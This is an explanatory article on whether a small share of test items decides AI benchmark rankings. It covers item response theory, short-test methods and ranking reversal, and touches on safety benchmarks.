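# Do a few test items decide AI benchmark rankings, and does the same hold for safety benchmarks?

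## What does it mean for a few items to determine a leaderboard?

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers give to AI models to compare them. Most current benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of questions and test language models, which write text in reply to text. Researchers average each model's results into a single score and publish the scores in order, as a leaderboard. Capability benchmarks test what a model can do, such as solving mathematics problems or answering exam questions in law and medicine. Safety benchmarks test how a model behaves when a request is dangerous, such as whether it refuses to help build a weapon and whether it still refuses when the user disguises the request.

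Running a modern set of benchmarks in full can take hundreds of thousands of model responses, so researchers have looked for shorter tests that give the same ranking. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) extend this research to safety in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, and mention in passing that fewer than 10 percent of the items on capability benchmarks determine most of the leaderboard.

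Saying that a few items "determine" a leaderboard could mean that a short test would give the same ranking, that the long test's power to rank models comes from a few special questions, or that removing a few questions would change the order of two models. These claims are easy to confuse, but each can be true while the others are false.

### Items, scores and rankings

An item is one test question or prompt together with the rule for scoring the answer. When M models answer N items, the results form a table called the response matrix, with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 if the model passed the item and a 0 if it failed. On a safety benchmark, passing usually means responding safely. Spagliardi and colleagues had results for 82 models on AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark of 5,694 prompts, so their matrix had about 467,000 cells. A model's score is the average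 of its row, and the leaderboard ranks models by score.

Averaging the matrix hides which items each model passed. Two models that both score 78 percent may have passed the same items or differ on hundreds. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the whole matrix because averages don't show whether a given question separates strong models from weak ones. The paper's accompanying archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

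On some test items, every model gets the same score. These zero-variance items add the same amount to every model's total, so they cannot affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on the items where at least two models' scores differ.

Two statistics measure how closely one ranking matches another. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the models' positions in the two lists, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of model pairs that the two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both can stay high when the lists disagree about which model is best. If two lists of ten models differ only in who comes first and who comes second, Spearman's correlation is 0.988 and Kendall's is 0.956.

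### How much one item reveals

Items on which models disagree can still differ a great deal in how much they reveal. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing, puts numbers on the difference. It estimates the ability of every model and the properties of every item together, from the response matrix. The two-parameter version gives the probability P that a model passes an item as

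P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Difficulty and ability are on the same scale, so a model with θ = b passes half the time. Discrimination is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. With a = 2, a model half a unit above b passes 73 percent of the time and a model half a unit below passes 27 percent. With a = 0.5, the figures are 56 and 44 percent, and it would take many such items to tell the two models apart.

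Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted models of this family to the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 11,873 items. One of their uses for the fitted numbers was to pick items by Fisher information, which measures how much one response to an item narrows the estimate of a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

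I = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when θ = b and the model has an even chance of passing. An item with a = 2 then gives 2² × 0.25 = 1.0 unit of information, and an item with a = 0.5 gives 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625. Information adds up across items, so sixteen items with a = 0.5 give as much as one with a = 2. They also leave the same uncertainty about the model's ability, because the standard error of the estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information.

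The sharp item's advantage, however, holds only for models whose ability is close to its difficulty. A model three units above the difficulty of both items passes the sharp one 99.8 percent of the time, so the evaluator learns almost nothing from a pass, and the item's information falls to 0.010. The blunt item still gives 0.037, nearly four times as much. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary benchmark whose items fall into three clusters, with difficulties of 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 6 to 7. If the best model has ability 4, a challenger cannot reliably overtake it until its own ability exceeds 6, because no item has a difficulty between 4 and 6. Which items are informative therefore depends on which models are being compared.

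A cruder measure of discrimination, which needs no fitted curve, is the correlation across models between the result on one item and the total on all the other items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports this correlation for 66 models on 567 items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It reaches 0.84 for one item. For others it is near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse on those items.

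### Three readings of the claim

Sufficiency is the claim that a small subset of items reproduces the full benchmark's ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines the task as choosing n of the N questions, then using a regression to predict the full score from the answers to those n. It evaluates the predictions by the typical size of their error (root mean squared error) and by Kendall's correlation between the predicted and true rankings. A short test that overestimates every model's score by five points would do poorly on the first measure but perfectly on the second, because the models would stay in the same order.

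If one subset is sufficient, other subsets might do equally well, and nothing follows about the items left out. Sufficiency is also weak evidence if the same models are used to choose the subset and to test it, since a long enough search through thousands of items may well find a hundred that happen to put twenty known models in the right order. The hundred items need to be tested on models that played no part in the search. Spagliardi and colleagues do this by setting ten models aside, choosing items with the remaining models, and measuring Spearman's correlation on the ten alone, repeated over 70 to 100 random splits.

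Concentration is a claim about particular items. It holds when a small share of the items has most of the ranking information and the remaining items rank models poorly. Its practical stakes also differ from those of sufficiency. If 200 identifiable prompts in a benchmark of 5,000 hold most of the ranking information, then a labelling error in those prompts, or a developer who trains on them, can distort the rankings far more than their small number would suggest.

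The third claim, reversal, is that deleting a few items changes the order of two models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, formalize this by asking whether any deletion of at most a given fraction of the data would change which models make up the top k. Checking every possible deletion is infeasible, so they approximate how much each data point contributes to the score gap between two models, remove the points that contribute most, and recompute the ranking exactly. Any reversal they report is therefore real, though the method can miss some.

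On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Removing 2 of the 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-place model had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking on MT-bench, a smaller comparison with 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Across the comparisons, pairs of models with close scores were easier to flip. Votes differ from benchmark items, and the scoring is more complicated than an average, but we can also ask whether removing a few items would change a benchmark's ranking.

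It matters that Huang and colleagues look for the worst case. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) checks a leaderboard of 47 models and 3,691 items for signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Removing the 215 items it flags, nearly 6 percent of the total, does not change the ranking, whereas removing 0.003 percent of the votes changes the top of another leaderboard. The two leaderboards use different data, and the deletions were also chosen differently. The 2 votes were picked because removing them would flip the order, while the 215 items were picked because they showed signs of leakage.

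### One benchmark of 1,000 items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. Every model on the leaderboard passes 700 of them, and every model fails another 150. That leaves 150 items on which models differ. A model's total is 700 plus however many of those 150 it passes, so a ranking by the 150 and a ranking by all 1,000 are the same list, with a rank correlation of exactly 1. Sufficiency holds at 15 percent of the benchmark, and no statistics are needed to see it. (It holds for these models. A new model that passed some of the items that had defeated all the others would gain points that the 150 cannot register.)

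Concentration also holds at 15 percent, because without the 150 items every model scores 700 out of 850 and they all tie. The example doesn't specify how the information is distributed among the 150. Suppose ten of them have a = 2, the other 140 have a = 0.5, and all of them match the ability of the model under test. The ten then contribute 10 units of Fisher information and the 140 contribute 8.75. One percent of the benchmark therefore provides 53 percent of the information, and it would be fair to say that ten items provide most of it. Yet the 140 items on their own would estimate the model's ability almost as precisely as the ten, with a standard error of 0.34 against 0.32. The definition of concentration therefore has to require that the leftover items fail on their own, because a majority share of the information in the other items doesn't guarantee that they will.

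Suppose two models on this leaderboard, A and B, score 780 and 776. They disagree on 30 items, of which A alone passes 17 and B alone passes 13. Deleting five of those 17 items, half a percent of the benchmark, lowers A's score to 775 and leaves B's at 776, which reverses their order.

Deleting any five of the 17 would have the same effect, however sharply those items discriminate between models. On a leaderboard of plain averages, the number of deletions needed to reverse two models is the gap between them, counted in items, plus one (as long as the trailing model passes at least one item that the leader fails). Reversal therefore depends on how close the two models are, and the five items are not influential in the way that a sharply discriminating item is.

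An order that a few chosen deletions can reverse may still be unlikely to change by accident. If an evaluator deleted five of the 1,000 items at random, the chance that all five came from A's 17 would be below one in a billion. Larger random cuts are more likely to change the order. If the evaluator kept a random half of the benchmark, B would finish ahead of A in about 18 percent of draws and tie with it in another 11 percent.

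### Why none of the three implies another

In the example all three claims hold together, which is perhaps how they come to be confused. Small changes pull them apart.

A small subset of items can be sufficient to reproduce a ranking even when the ranking isn't concentrated in those items. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 interchangeable items, all with the same difficulty and discrimination, and three models pass 90, 70 and 50 percent of them. A random 100 items will rank the models correctly more than 99 percent of the time because the models are so far apart. The other 900 items will do so even more reliably, so there is nothing special about the 100. Neighbouring models are 200 items apart, so reversing any two would require deleting at least 201 items.

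A small share of the items can also determine a ranking even when deleting a few items can't reverse it. In the earlier example, every model passes the same 700 items and fails the same 150. If five models score 720, 750, 780, 810 and 840 on that benchmark, the remaining 150 items alone determine the ranking, but reversing any pair of models requires deleting at least 31 items.

Information about ability can be concentrated in a few items without those items being sufficient to reproduce the leaderboard. The few items would rank models by ability, but the leaderboard ranks them by average score, which gives bad items the same weight as good ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 good items, on which eleven models score 45, 46 and so on up to 55, in exact order of ability, and 900 items so badly worded that every model's result is a coin toss. All of the information about ability is in the 100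 good items. But a model's total on the other 900 varies by chance with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is larger than the whole ten-point range on the good items, so the order on the good items would correlate at only about 0.2 with the order on the full benchmark. An evaluator who judged the good items by their agreement with the published leaderboard would discard them. The case is extreme, but it shows a limit of every study that treats the full benchmark's ranking as the correct one.

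Reversal can occur without sufficiency or concentration. Suppose twenty models score 500, 501, 502 and so on up to 519 on interchangeable items. Deleting two well-chosen items reverses any neighbouring pair. There is no concentration, because no item is more informative than another. There is no sufficiency either, because no short test will reliably recover the ranking. On a hundred items, the best and worst models are expected to differ by about two items, while chance differences between two models are typically about seven items if the models' failures are unrelated.

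### What a random subset can show

Studies of short tests usually include a baseline of items drawn at random. When the random items reproduce the leaderboard well, that supports sufficiency, because a few items are enough to recover the ranking, but it is evidence against concentration, because it suggests that the information behind the ranking is spread across many items.

Suppose that only 100 items in a 1,000-item benchmark carried the information needed to rank the models. A random sample of 100 items would include about ten of them. If that sample still reproduced the ranking, then either the supposition was wrong and other items carried the information too, or about ten of the 100 were enough. In both cases the benchmark is redundant, meaning that many of its items can stand in for one another. Spagliardi and colleagues found that a small random subset of AIR-Bench 2024 came close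 to the full ranking, and they infer that its prompts are substantially redundant.

Evidence for concentration requires two comparisons. A deliberately chosen subset should rank new models better than a random subset of the same size, and the remaining items should rank them worse than a random subset of their own size. The first comparison is not enough, because the chosen subset may do better only by being a somewhat more efficient selection from a pool in which nearly every item works. The ten sharp and 140 blunt items above would produce that pattern.

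The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, and hardly at all on what share of the benchmark they make up. It is therefore easier to match a full benchmark with fewer than 10 percent of its items when the benchmark is very long. *CoT-Core* (2026), which presents a method for choosing evaluation subsets, reports that a random 1 percent of MMLU scores 0.97 on its similarity measure, while a random 20 percent of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, scores only 0.66. MMLU has about 14,000 questions and GPQA a few hundred, so the MMLU sample has about 140 items and the GPQA sample has fewer. This difference in sample size probably explains part of the gap, so the gap may overstate how much more redundant MMLU is. The two benchmarks may also differ in other ways, such as how far apart the models' scores are.

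## How few items reproduce the ranking on capability benchmarks?

Spagliardi and colleagues cite Rodriguez and colleagues' study of SQuAD 2.0 for their figure of fewer than 10 percent. But neither the study's main text nor its appendices give that figure, or any other share of the items that determines the order of the models.

The study by Rodriguez and colleagues includes two figures of about 10 percent, but neither concerns the ranking. They held back 10 percent of the responses to check that their fitted models could predict results they had not seen. They also estimated a ceiling for each item, which is the highest chance that any model, however able, has of passing it. A wrong or incomplete answer key lowers this ceiling, and it was below 0.93 for about a tenth of the items.

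The study's closest result to the claim comes from an experiment on choosing items, reported in a chart. If Spagliardi and colleagues had a particular result in mind, it was probably this one.

### The SQuAD experiment

SQuAD 2.0 gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question that the passage may or may not answer. The data included about 1.9 million results from 161 models on the development set. Of those models, 115 also had results on a separate test set.

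The experiment simulates the arrival of new models. Rodriguez and colleagues used 80 percent of the models to estimate the properties of the items. The other 20 percent played the newcomers, and the task was to rank them from as few of their results as possible. Five rules for choosing items competed:

- items at random
- the most difficult items
- the most discriminating items
- the items with the highest sum of difficulty and discrimination
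- the items with the most Fisher information about the newcomers

The information rule started with the 25 most discriminating items. It then estimated each newcomer's ability from the results so far, calculated how much information each remaining item would provide about each newcomer's ability, and summed these amounts across the newcomers to choose the next items. All the newcomers therefore took the same short test. For each rule and sample size, Rodriguez and colleagues computed Kendall's correlation between the rankings on the sample and on the complete data, over ten trials.

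With few items, three of the four deliberate rules ranked the newcomers better than random choice did, while choosing the hardest items did worse. The information rule lagged at the start, and Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that its early ability estimates were too unstable to guide the choice of items. The rules converged as the samples grew.

The chart runs from about ten items to about ten thousand and doesn't mark a point where the ranking is settled. A high correlation at 1,187 items, a tenth of the benchmark, would show that those items are enough to reproduce most of the leaderboard, but not that they determine it, since a random tenth might do as well.

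A random tenth should do well here because 1,187 questions is a large sample. Suppose two models are two points apart on the full set and disagree on 15 percent of the items. Across random samples of 1,187 items, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the better model stays ahead in about 97 percent of samples. The calculation does not assume that some items are better than others.

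The agreement between SQuAD's full development set and its test set is one standard for judging whether a subset reproduces most of the leaderboard. The two rankings of 115 models by average score have a Kendall correlation of 0.953, so roughly 150 of the 6,555 pairs of models are in opposite orders. A subset that matched the development ranking at 0.95 would therefore reproduce it about as closely as the full development set reproduces the test ranking. To match it much more closely, the subset would have to reproduce differences between models that arise only from which questions happened to be sampled.

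Rodriguez and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept on one benchmark and warn that the results may not generalize. The sentence that cites them is about capability benchmarks in general. Their paper therefore does not support the 10 percent figure, at least not as a stated result, and the figure needs other evidence.

### A hundred questions in place of 14,000

Later studies make a much stronger case that a small subset is enough, using far less than 10 percent of the items. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) estimated models' MMLU scores from 100 of the benchmark's roughly 14,000 questions, or 0.7 percent. For models released shortly before the paper appeared, the estimates missed the true scores by an average of 1.9 percentage points. The paper also reports errors of about 2 points on three other collections of benchmarks, using 100 items for each component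 benchmark.

One of their methods for choosing the 100 questions uses the response matrix. A clustering algorithm sorts the items into 100 groups according to which earlier models passed them, and the item nearest the centre of each group, called an anchor point, goes into the short test. Each anchor point counts in proportion to the size of its group, so a new model that passes the anchor point of a 300-item group gets credit for all 300 items. This fails when the similarity between items is accidental, for instance when the new model specializes in one domain and does not follow the pattern of the earlier ones. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore also cluster the items by their fitted IRT properties, using a version of IRT that gives each model several abilities instead of one.

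The method selects anchor points that each resemble many other items. It works to the extent that most questions have close substitutes, so that one can stand in for a few hundred others. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the ranking depends on a few particular items.

The estimate does not come from the 100 answers alone, either. The basic estimator is

estimated score = w × (pass rate on the n items taken) + (1 − w) × (mean predicted chance of passing the other N − n items)

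where w = n/N. The predicted chances come from the IRT model, after the new model's answers have fixed its abilities. With 100 items out of 14,000, w is 0.007, so more than 99 percent of the estimate is a prediction about questions that the new model never saw. The prediction depends on item properties that Maia Polo and colleagues estimated from the complete results of other models (395 of them in all, by a later count). A hundred questions are enough to place a new model once many others have taken the full benchmark.

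The predictions can be biased if the IRT model is wrong, and a larger sample doesn't make that bias go away. The best-performing estimator therefore mixes in the direct, weighted pass rate on the short test, which has little bias but varies a lot by chance. For a random sample, the weight on the direct pass rate is

λ = b² / (s²/n + b²)

where b is the estimated bias of the IRT prediction and s² is the variance of a single result. If s² is 0.2 and b is 3 points, or 0.03, the direct pass rate gets a weight of 0.31 at 100 items and 0.82 at 1,000. The more questions the new model answers, the less the estimate relies on its resemblance to earlier models.

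An average error of 2 points is small for a score but can still put models in the wrong order. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent across models, two models with true scores 2 points apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 29 percent of the time, and two models 10 points apart almost never. Similar models probably have similar errors, which would make these mistakes rarer. A 100-item test can therefore separate MMLU's strong models from its weak ones, but it can't reliably show which of two close models is ahead.

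### Fewer than 3 percent of six benchmarks

In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) collected item-level results for 6,875 language models, of which 5,055 had taken all six benchmarks on a public leaderboard. The benchmarks were MMLU and five tests covering school mathematics, science knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and pronoun resolution, with 28,632 items in total. The final short test has 858 of these items, just under 3 percent.

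Kipnis and colleagues first removed items that could contribute little to any ranking: those that more than 95 percent of models passed, those with almost no variation, and those whose results had no correlation with the total score. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of a given size from the remaining items in each benchmark, fitted a curve predicting the full score from each subset's score, and kept the subset that predicted best on models outside the fitting sample. This cut each benchmark to 350 items. Finally, they fitted IRT models to those items and filtered them by how much information they gave about ability, to keep questions suited to the whole range from weak to strong models.

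On held-out models, the 858 items reproduced individual benchmark scores with an average root mean squared error of 1.24 points, and the mean score over all six benchmarks with an error of 0.58. By the same rough calculation as before, an error of 0.58 would put two models one point apart in the wrong order about 11 percent of the time. The average absolute error was about half of what Maia Polo and colleagues had reported. Kipnis and colleagues attribute the earlier method's weaker results partly to its IRT models, which used up to 15 abilities to describe each tested model and had too many parameters to estimate reliably from 395 models.

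The 858-item test beat the best of 10,000 random subsets of matching size on every benchmark, but the median random subset still had an error below 3 points, even with 200 items or fewer per benchmark. Kipnis and colleagues conclude that many different subsets are informative and that "few items are uninformative". This comes close to denying that a few items decide the rankings, although people might easily cite the study as evidence that they do.

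Kipnis and colleagues drew their random subsets after removing items that were too easy or unrelated to the total, so the remark applies only to the items that remained. A benchmark with many items of the removed kind could still have its information in a minority of its items. On the other hand, the advantage of the 858 items over the random subsets may not be entirely due to the items. Kipnis and colleagues predicted the full score from a count of passes on the random subsets, but the final test used fitted abilities, which take account of which items a model passed.

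Kipnis and colleagues also release a second version of the short test that shares no items with the first, for people who evaluate the same model repeatedly and don't want to tune it to one set of questions. This suggests that the items in the first version don't contain most of the information needed to rank models.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Fluid Benchmarking chooses questions separately for each model, whereas the short tests described so far give every model the same ones. Hofmann and colleagues introduced it for capability benchmarks in 2025, and Spagliardi and colleagues later applied it to safety benchmarks. It starts with each item's IRT properties, estimated from other models' results, and a guess that the new model's ability is zero, the middle of the scale. The program picks the item with the most Fisher information at that ability, records whether the model passes, updates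 the ability estimate and picks again. A model that keeps passing soon gets harder questions. The procedure stops after a fixed number of items, and the final ability estimate is the model's score.

Choosing questions to match each model's ability can save items because a strong model isn't given questions it is almost certain to pass. It changes what "a few items determine the ranking" could mean. If each model takes 50 questions, a leaderboard of 80 models might use a few hundred different ones. The result would show that 50 well-chosen answers per model are enough, but the ranking would not have come from any single set of 50 items. The sets will overlap, since an item's information grows with the square of its discrimination and the rule repeatedly selects the most discriminating items near a given ability. The amount of overlap would be a useful measure of how far the ranking depends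 on a few items, and it can't be worked out from the number of items saved alone.

Hofmann and colleagues also introduced a measure of validity based on models' accuracy on other benchmarks, whereas the studies above treat the full benchmark's own ranking as correct. According to Spagliardi and colleagues, however, the work on Fluid Benchmarking assumes that adaptive selection generally helps, without establishing when or by how much.

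### How much the choice of items matters

These methods choose items carefully and then predict scores with a statistical model, so a good result could be due to either step. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) separated the two steps and compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with between 83 and 448 models on each. All the benchmarks test language models except ImageNet, which tests image classifiers. In the main experiments, each method was given a new model's results on only 50 items, which is 18 percent of the smallest benchmark (277 items) and 0.1 percent of the largest (50,000 items).

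In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned three quarters of the models to the calibration cohort, whose full results the method could learn from, and predicted the scores of the rest. They repeated the split 100 times and measured the average absolute difference between predicted and true scores.

Averaging a new model's results on 50 random items gave an error of 4.8 points. The *tinyBenchmarks* estimator, which uses anchor points and an IRT model, reduced the error to 3.3 points. A much simpler method reduced it to 2.9 points. It fits a regression on the calibration cohort to predict a model's full score from its individual results on 50 random items. Because the items were still random, the whole improvement over averaging came from the prediction.

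The best method drew 10,000 random sets of 50 items, fitted the regression to each and kept the set that predicted best in cross-validation, much like the first stage of *metabench*. This search reduced the error from 2.9 to 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that item selection matters relatively little and that the main gain comes from learning to predict the mean.

The 0.2-point advantage over drawing items at random is some evidence against concentration, because a method that found a few highly informative items should have had a much larger advantage. But the random search alone could have missed such items. If 50 items in a benchmark of 1,000 held most of the information, a random set of 50 would contain two or three of them on average, and even the best of 10,000 sets would probably contain only nine or ten.

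Two other methods in the comparison had a better chance of finding a core set of items. One used a regression that keeps only the most predictive items by giving the rest a weight of zero. The other used gradient descent to adjust the choice of items and the regression weights together. Both had access to every item in the benchmark, yet their errors were 3.6 and 3.0 points, no better than the 2.9 of a random set. These methods can overfit when the cohort has fewer than a hundred models, as it did on many of the benchmarks, so a larger cohort might still reveal a core. Still, the comparison is the most direct evidence so far on which items a short test needs, and it suggests that nearly any items will work for estimating scores.

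Zhang and colleagues overstate the point when they write that a plain random average with twice the data beats every other method, even in this first experiment. In their own results, the search method with 50 items has an average error of 2.7 points and the simple regression 2.9, against 3.3 for a plain average of 100 random items. With 100 items, the search method's average error is 2.0, against 2.1 for a plain average of 200. A fair summary is that prediction helps somewhat more than doubling a very short test and about as much as doubling a longer one.

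The table sets the four studies side by side. Errors are in percentage points of score.

| Study | Data | Short test | Closeness to the full benchmark | Comparison with random items | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | 161 models, 11,873 items | Samples of about 10 to 10,000 items | Rank correlation that rises with sample size, no threshold given | Three of four rules better with few items, little difference later | Sufficiency |
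| Maia Polo and colleagues | 395 models, about 14,000 items for MMLU | 100 items (0.7%) | Average error 1.9 | At 100 items across 19 benchmarks, 2.1 against 3.3 for a plain average | Sufficiency, for scores |
| Kipnis and colleagues | Over 5,000 models, 28,632 items | 858 items (3%) | Root mean squared error 1.24 per benchmark, 0.58 overall | Better than the best of 10,000 random subsets, whose median error was below 3 | Sufficiency, with evidence against concentration |
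| Zhang and colleagues | 83 to 448 models on each of 19 benchmarks | 50 items (0.1% to 18%) | Average error 2.7 for the best method | 4.8 for a plain average, 2.9 with a regression | Sufficiency for similar models, with evidence against concentration |

These experiments provide no evidence about reversal, because none deletes items to reverse the order of two models. They also test concentration only partly, because none ranks new models by all the leftover items. The second version of *metabench* comes closest, since it consists entirely of items that the first version left out.

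### Models stronger than the calibration cohort

The first experiment drew the new models and the calibration cohort from the same pool, but people who run benchmarks usually care about a new model that may well be better than every model they have results for.

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models on each benchmark by full score, fitted the methods only on the bottom half, and tested them on predicting the scores of the top 30 percent. A plain average of 50 random items, which uses no data from other models, had an error of 4.6 points, hardly changed from the first experiment. The simple regression's error rose from 2.9 to 13.6 points. The search method, which did best in the first experiment, rose from 2.7 to 12.8 points and was worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks.

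More questions barely helped the simple regression. With 200 items per model, its error was still 11.1 points, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0. Errors due to chance shrink as the sample grows, so most of the regression's error must be bias. The regression was fitted on weak models to predict full-benchmark scores from item results, and none of those models scored as high as the models it now has to predict. It presumably underestimates the strong models' scores.

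The IRT-based estimator from *tinyBenchmarks* held up much better, with an error of 4.7 points at 50 items, perhaps because it also uses the direct pass rate on the anchor points. But it lost the advantage over a plain average of random items that it had among similar models, and at 200 items its error was slightly larger, at 2.5 points against 2.0.

One method kept an advantage in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a technique in statistics called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It starts with a random sample of items. A regression, fitted separately for each new model, predicts its result on an item from the earlier models' results on the same item. The estimate is then

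estimated score = (pass rate on the sample) + (1 − n/N) × (mean prediction on the other items − mean prediction on the sample)

Suppose a new model passes 70 percent of its sample, and the predictions average 71 percent on the sample and 74 percent on the rest of the benchmark. The sample was evidently a little harder than the benchmark as a whole, so if the sample is only a small part of the benchmark, the estimate rises to about 73 percent. If the earlier models don't help predict the new model's results, the regression predicts much the same result for every item, the difference between the two averages is close to zero, and the estimate falls back to the plain pass rate. The method therefore does little worse than the plain pass rate on an unfamiliar model. On the stronger models, it beat the plain pass rate on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but only modestly, with an error of 4.0 points against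 4.6. With 200 items, both had an error of 2.0 points.

Strength is only one way for a new model to be unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each new model was to the calibration cohort, with the formula

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

averaged over the cohort. Agreement is the share of items on which two models both pass or both fail, and the expected value is what two unrelated models with the same scores would reach by chance. Two models that each pass 80 percent of the items would agree on 68 percent by chance (64 percent where both pass and 4 percent where both fail). If they actually agree on 84 percent, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, the less similar a model was to the cohort, the larger the error tended to be. On ImageNet the weighting method with 50 items beat the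 plain average with 100 overall, but lost to it on the least similar models.

This is the strongest objection to replacing full benchmarks with short tests, but it concerns scores, and Zhang and colleagues do not report rank correlations. An equal bias on all the new models would not change their order relative to each other, but it could misplace them among older models. For example, if three new models have true scores of 85, 88 and 91 and the regression predicts each 13 points too low, all three would rank below an older model with a full-benchmark score of 80, even though they beat it. The damage to a ranking therefore depends on whether it mixes predicted scores with full-benchmark scores, and on how much the bias varies between models, which the average errors don't show.

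Ranking every model by ability on the same short test would avoid mixing the two kinds of score, but a short test that reproduces today's leaderboard might still not reproduce next year's. Items chosen for their information about weak models are mostly near those models' level, and they may not separate two much stronger models that the omitted items could have told apart.

### Prediction without a shared subset

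Newer work has mostly tried to improve the prediction step. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* reports that existing methods get much better if they use kernel ridge regression, which can fit curves as well as straight lines, to predict the full score from the short test. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that prediction matters most, but the paper gives question selection a larger role than they do. It adds a rule that looks for questions closely related to the full score but only weakly related to one another. Except where data are very scarce, combining this rule with kernel ridge regression gives smaller errors and better rank correlations than earlier methods. The gain from avoiding overlap between questions is another sign of redundancy.

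The methods above need every model in the calibration cohort to have answered every question. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) instead works from whatever answers evaluators have saved, even if different models answered different questions. It represents the answers themselves as lists of numbers, rather than recording only pass or fail, and uses them to place each model in a space where models that respond alike are close together. It then predicts a model's scores from its position. The paper proves that this method needs no more queries than methods that use only answers to shared questions, and tests it on two large benchmark suites with as few as one or eight questions per model and task.

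The test uses eight questions per task and has no fixed list of them, so the ranking can't be attributed to a particular subset. Such short tests are possible because models respond in regular ways, which lets results on some questions predict results on many others.

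## Why does the ranking information gather in a few items?

A short test can reproduce a leaderboard either because some items affect the ranking much more than others (concentration) or because the items are so alike that almost any selection of them gives much the same ranking (redundancy). Concentration arises when every model passes or fails many of the items, when items differ in how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones, when most items are too easy or too hard for the models, or when answer keys are wrong or ambiguous. Near-duplicate items, a single broad ability behind most responses, and a pool of models that differ widely in ability produce only redundancy.

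### Items that every model passes or fails

Zero-variance items, on which every model scores the same, are the simplest source of concentration because only the other items can affect the ranking. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models, from a small open one with 0.8 billion parameters to the strongest commercial ones, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Every model that writes text gave the same answer on 1,685 items, or 8 percent. Most of these answers were correct, and many of the items came from safety categories.

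Removing 8 percent of the items leaves 92 percent, so this alone doesn't explain how a ranking could rest on a tenth of them. Other benchmarks have a larger share of inert items. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) put each question 20 times to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For each question, they fitted the curve that came closest to the results without ever falling as the models got stronger. On PopQA, a set of short-answer questions, the curve was flat for 62 percent of the questions. These include questions that all six models passed or all six failed, and others on which the stronger models did no better or did worse. That still leaves 38 percent of the questions to rank the models.

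The share of inert items grows as models improve, because items that used to separate models become items that all of them pass. This is part of what researchers call saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define a benchmark as saturated when its top models cannot be told apart statistically and their scores are near the highest the benchmark allows. Their index for 60 benchmarks compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

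S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / (standard error of the difference)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores lie within the margin of error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks was 43 percent among those less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

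The count of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats long benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a benchmark of n items had only √n, to stop a few very long benchmarks from dominating. Take a benchmark of 10,000 items on which the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth best scores 88 percent. It is treated as having 100 items, so its index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 items, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual item counts, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18 percent of them remained in the same saturation category.

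The index also doesn't measure concentration directly, because it measures how close the top scores are, not how many items the models get the same result on. Two models that both score 60 percent could disagree on as many as 80 percent of the items, but models near the ceiling have much less room to differ. If both score at least 95 percent, each fails at most 5 percent of the items, so they can disagree on at most 10 percent, and only those items determine their order. Far more of the same benchmark's items may separate weaker models.

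### How differences in discrimination add up

Because Fisher information grows with the square of discrimination, a moderate spread in discrimination becomes a large spread in information. A simple illustration shows how large. Suppose discrimination a follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let c be the coefficient of variation of a, its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a log-normal distribution,

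σ = √ln(1 + c²)

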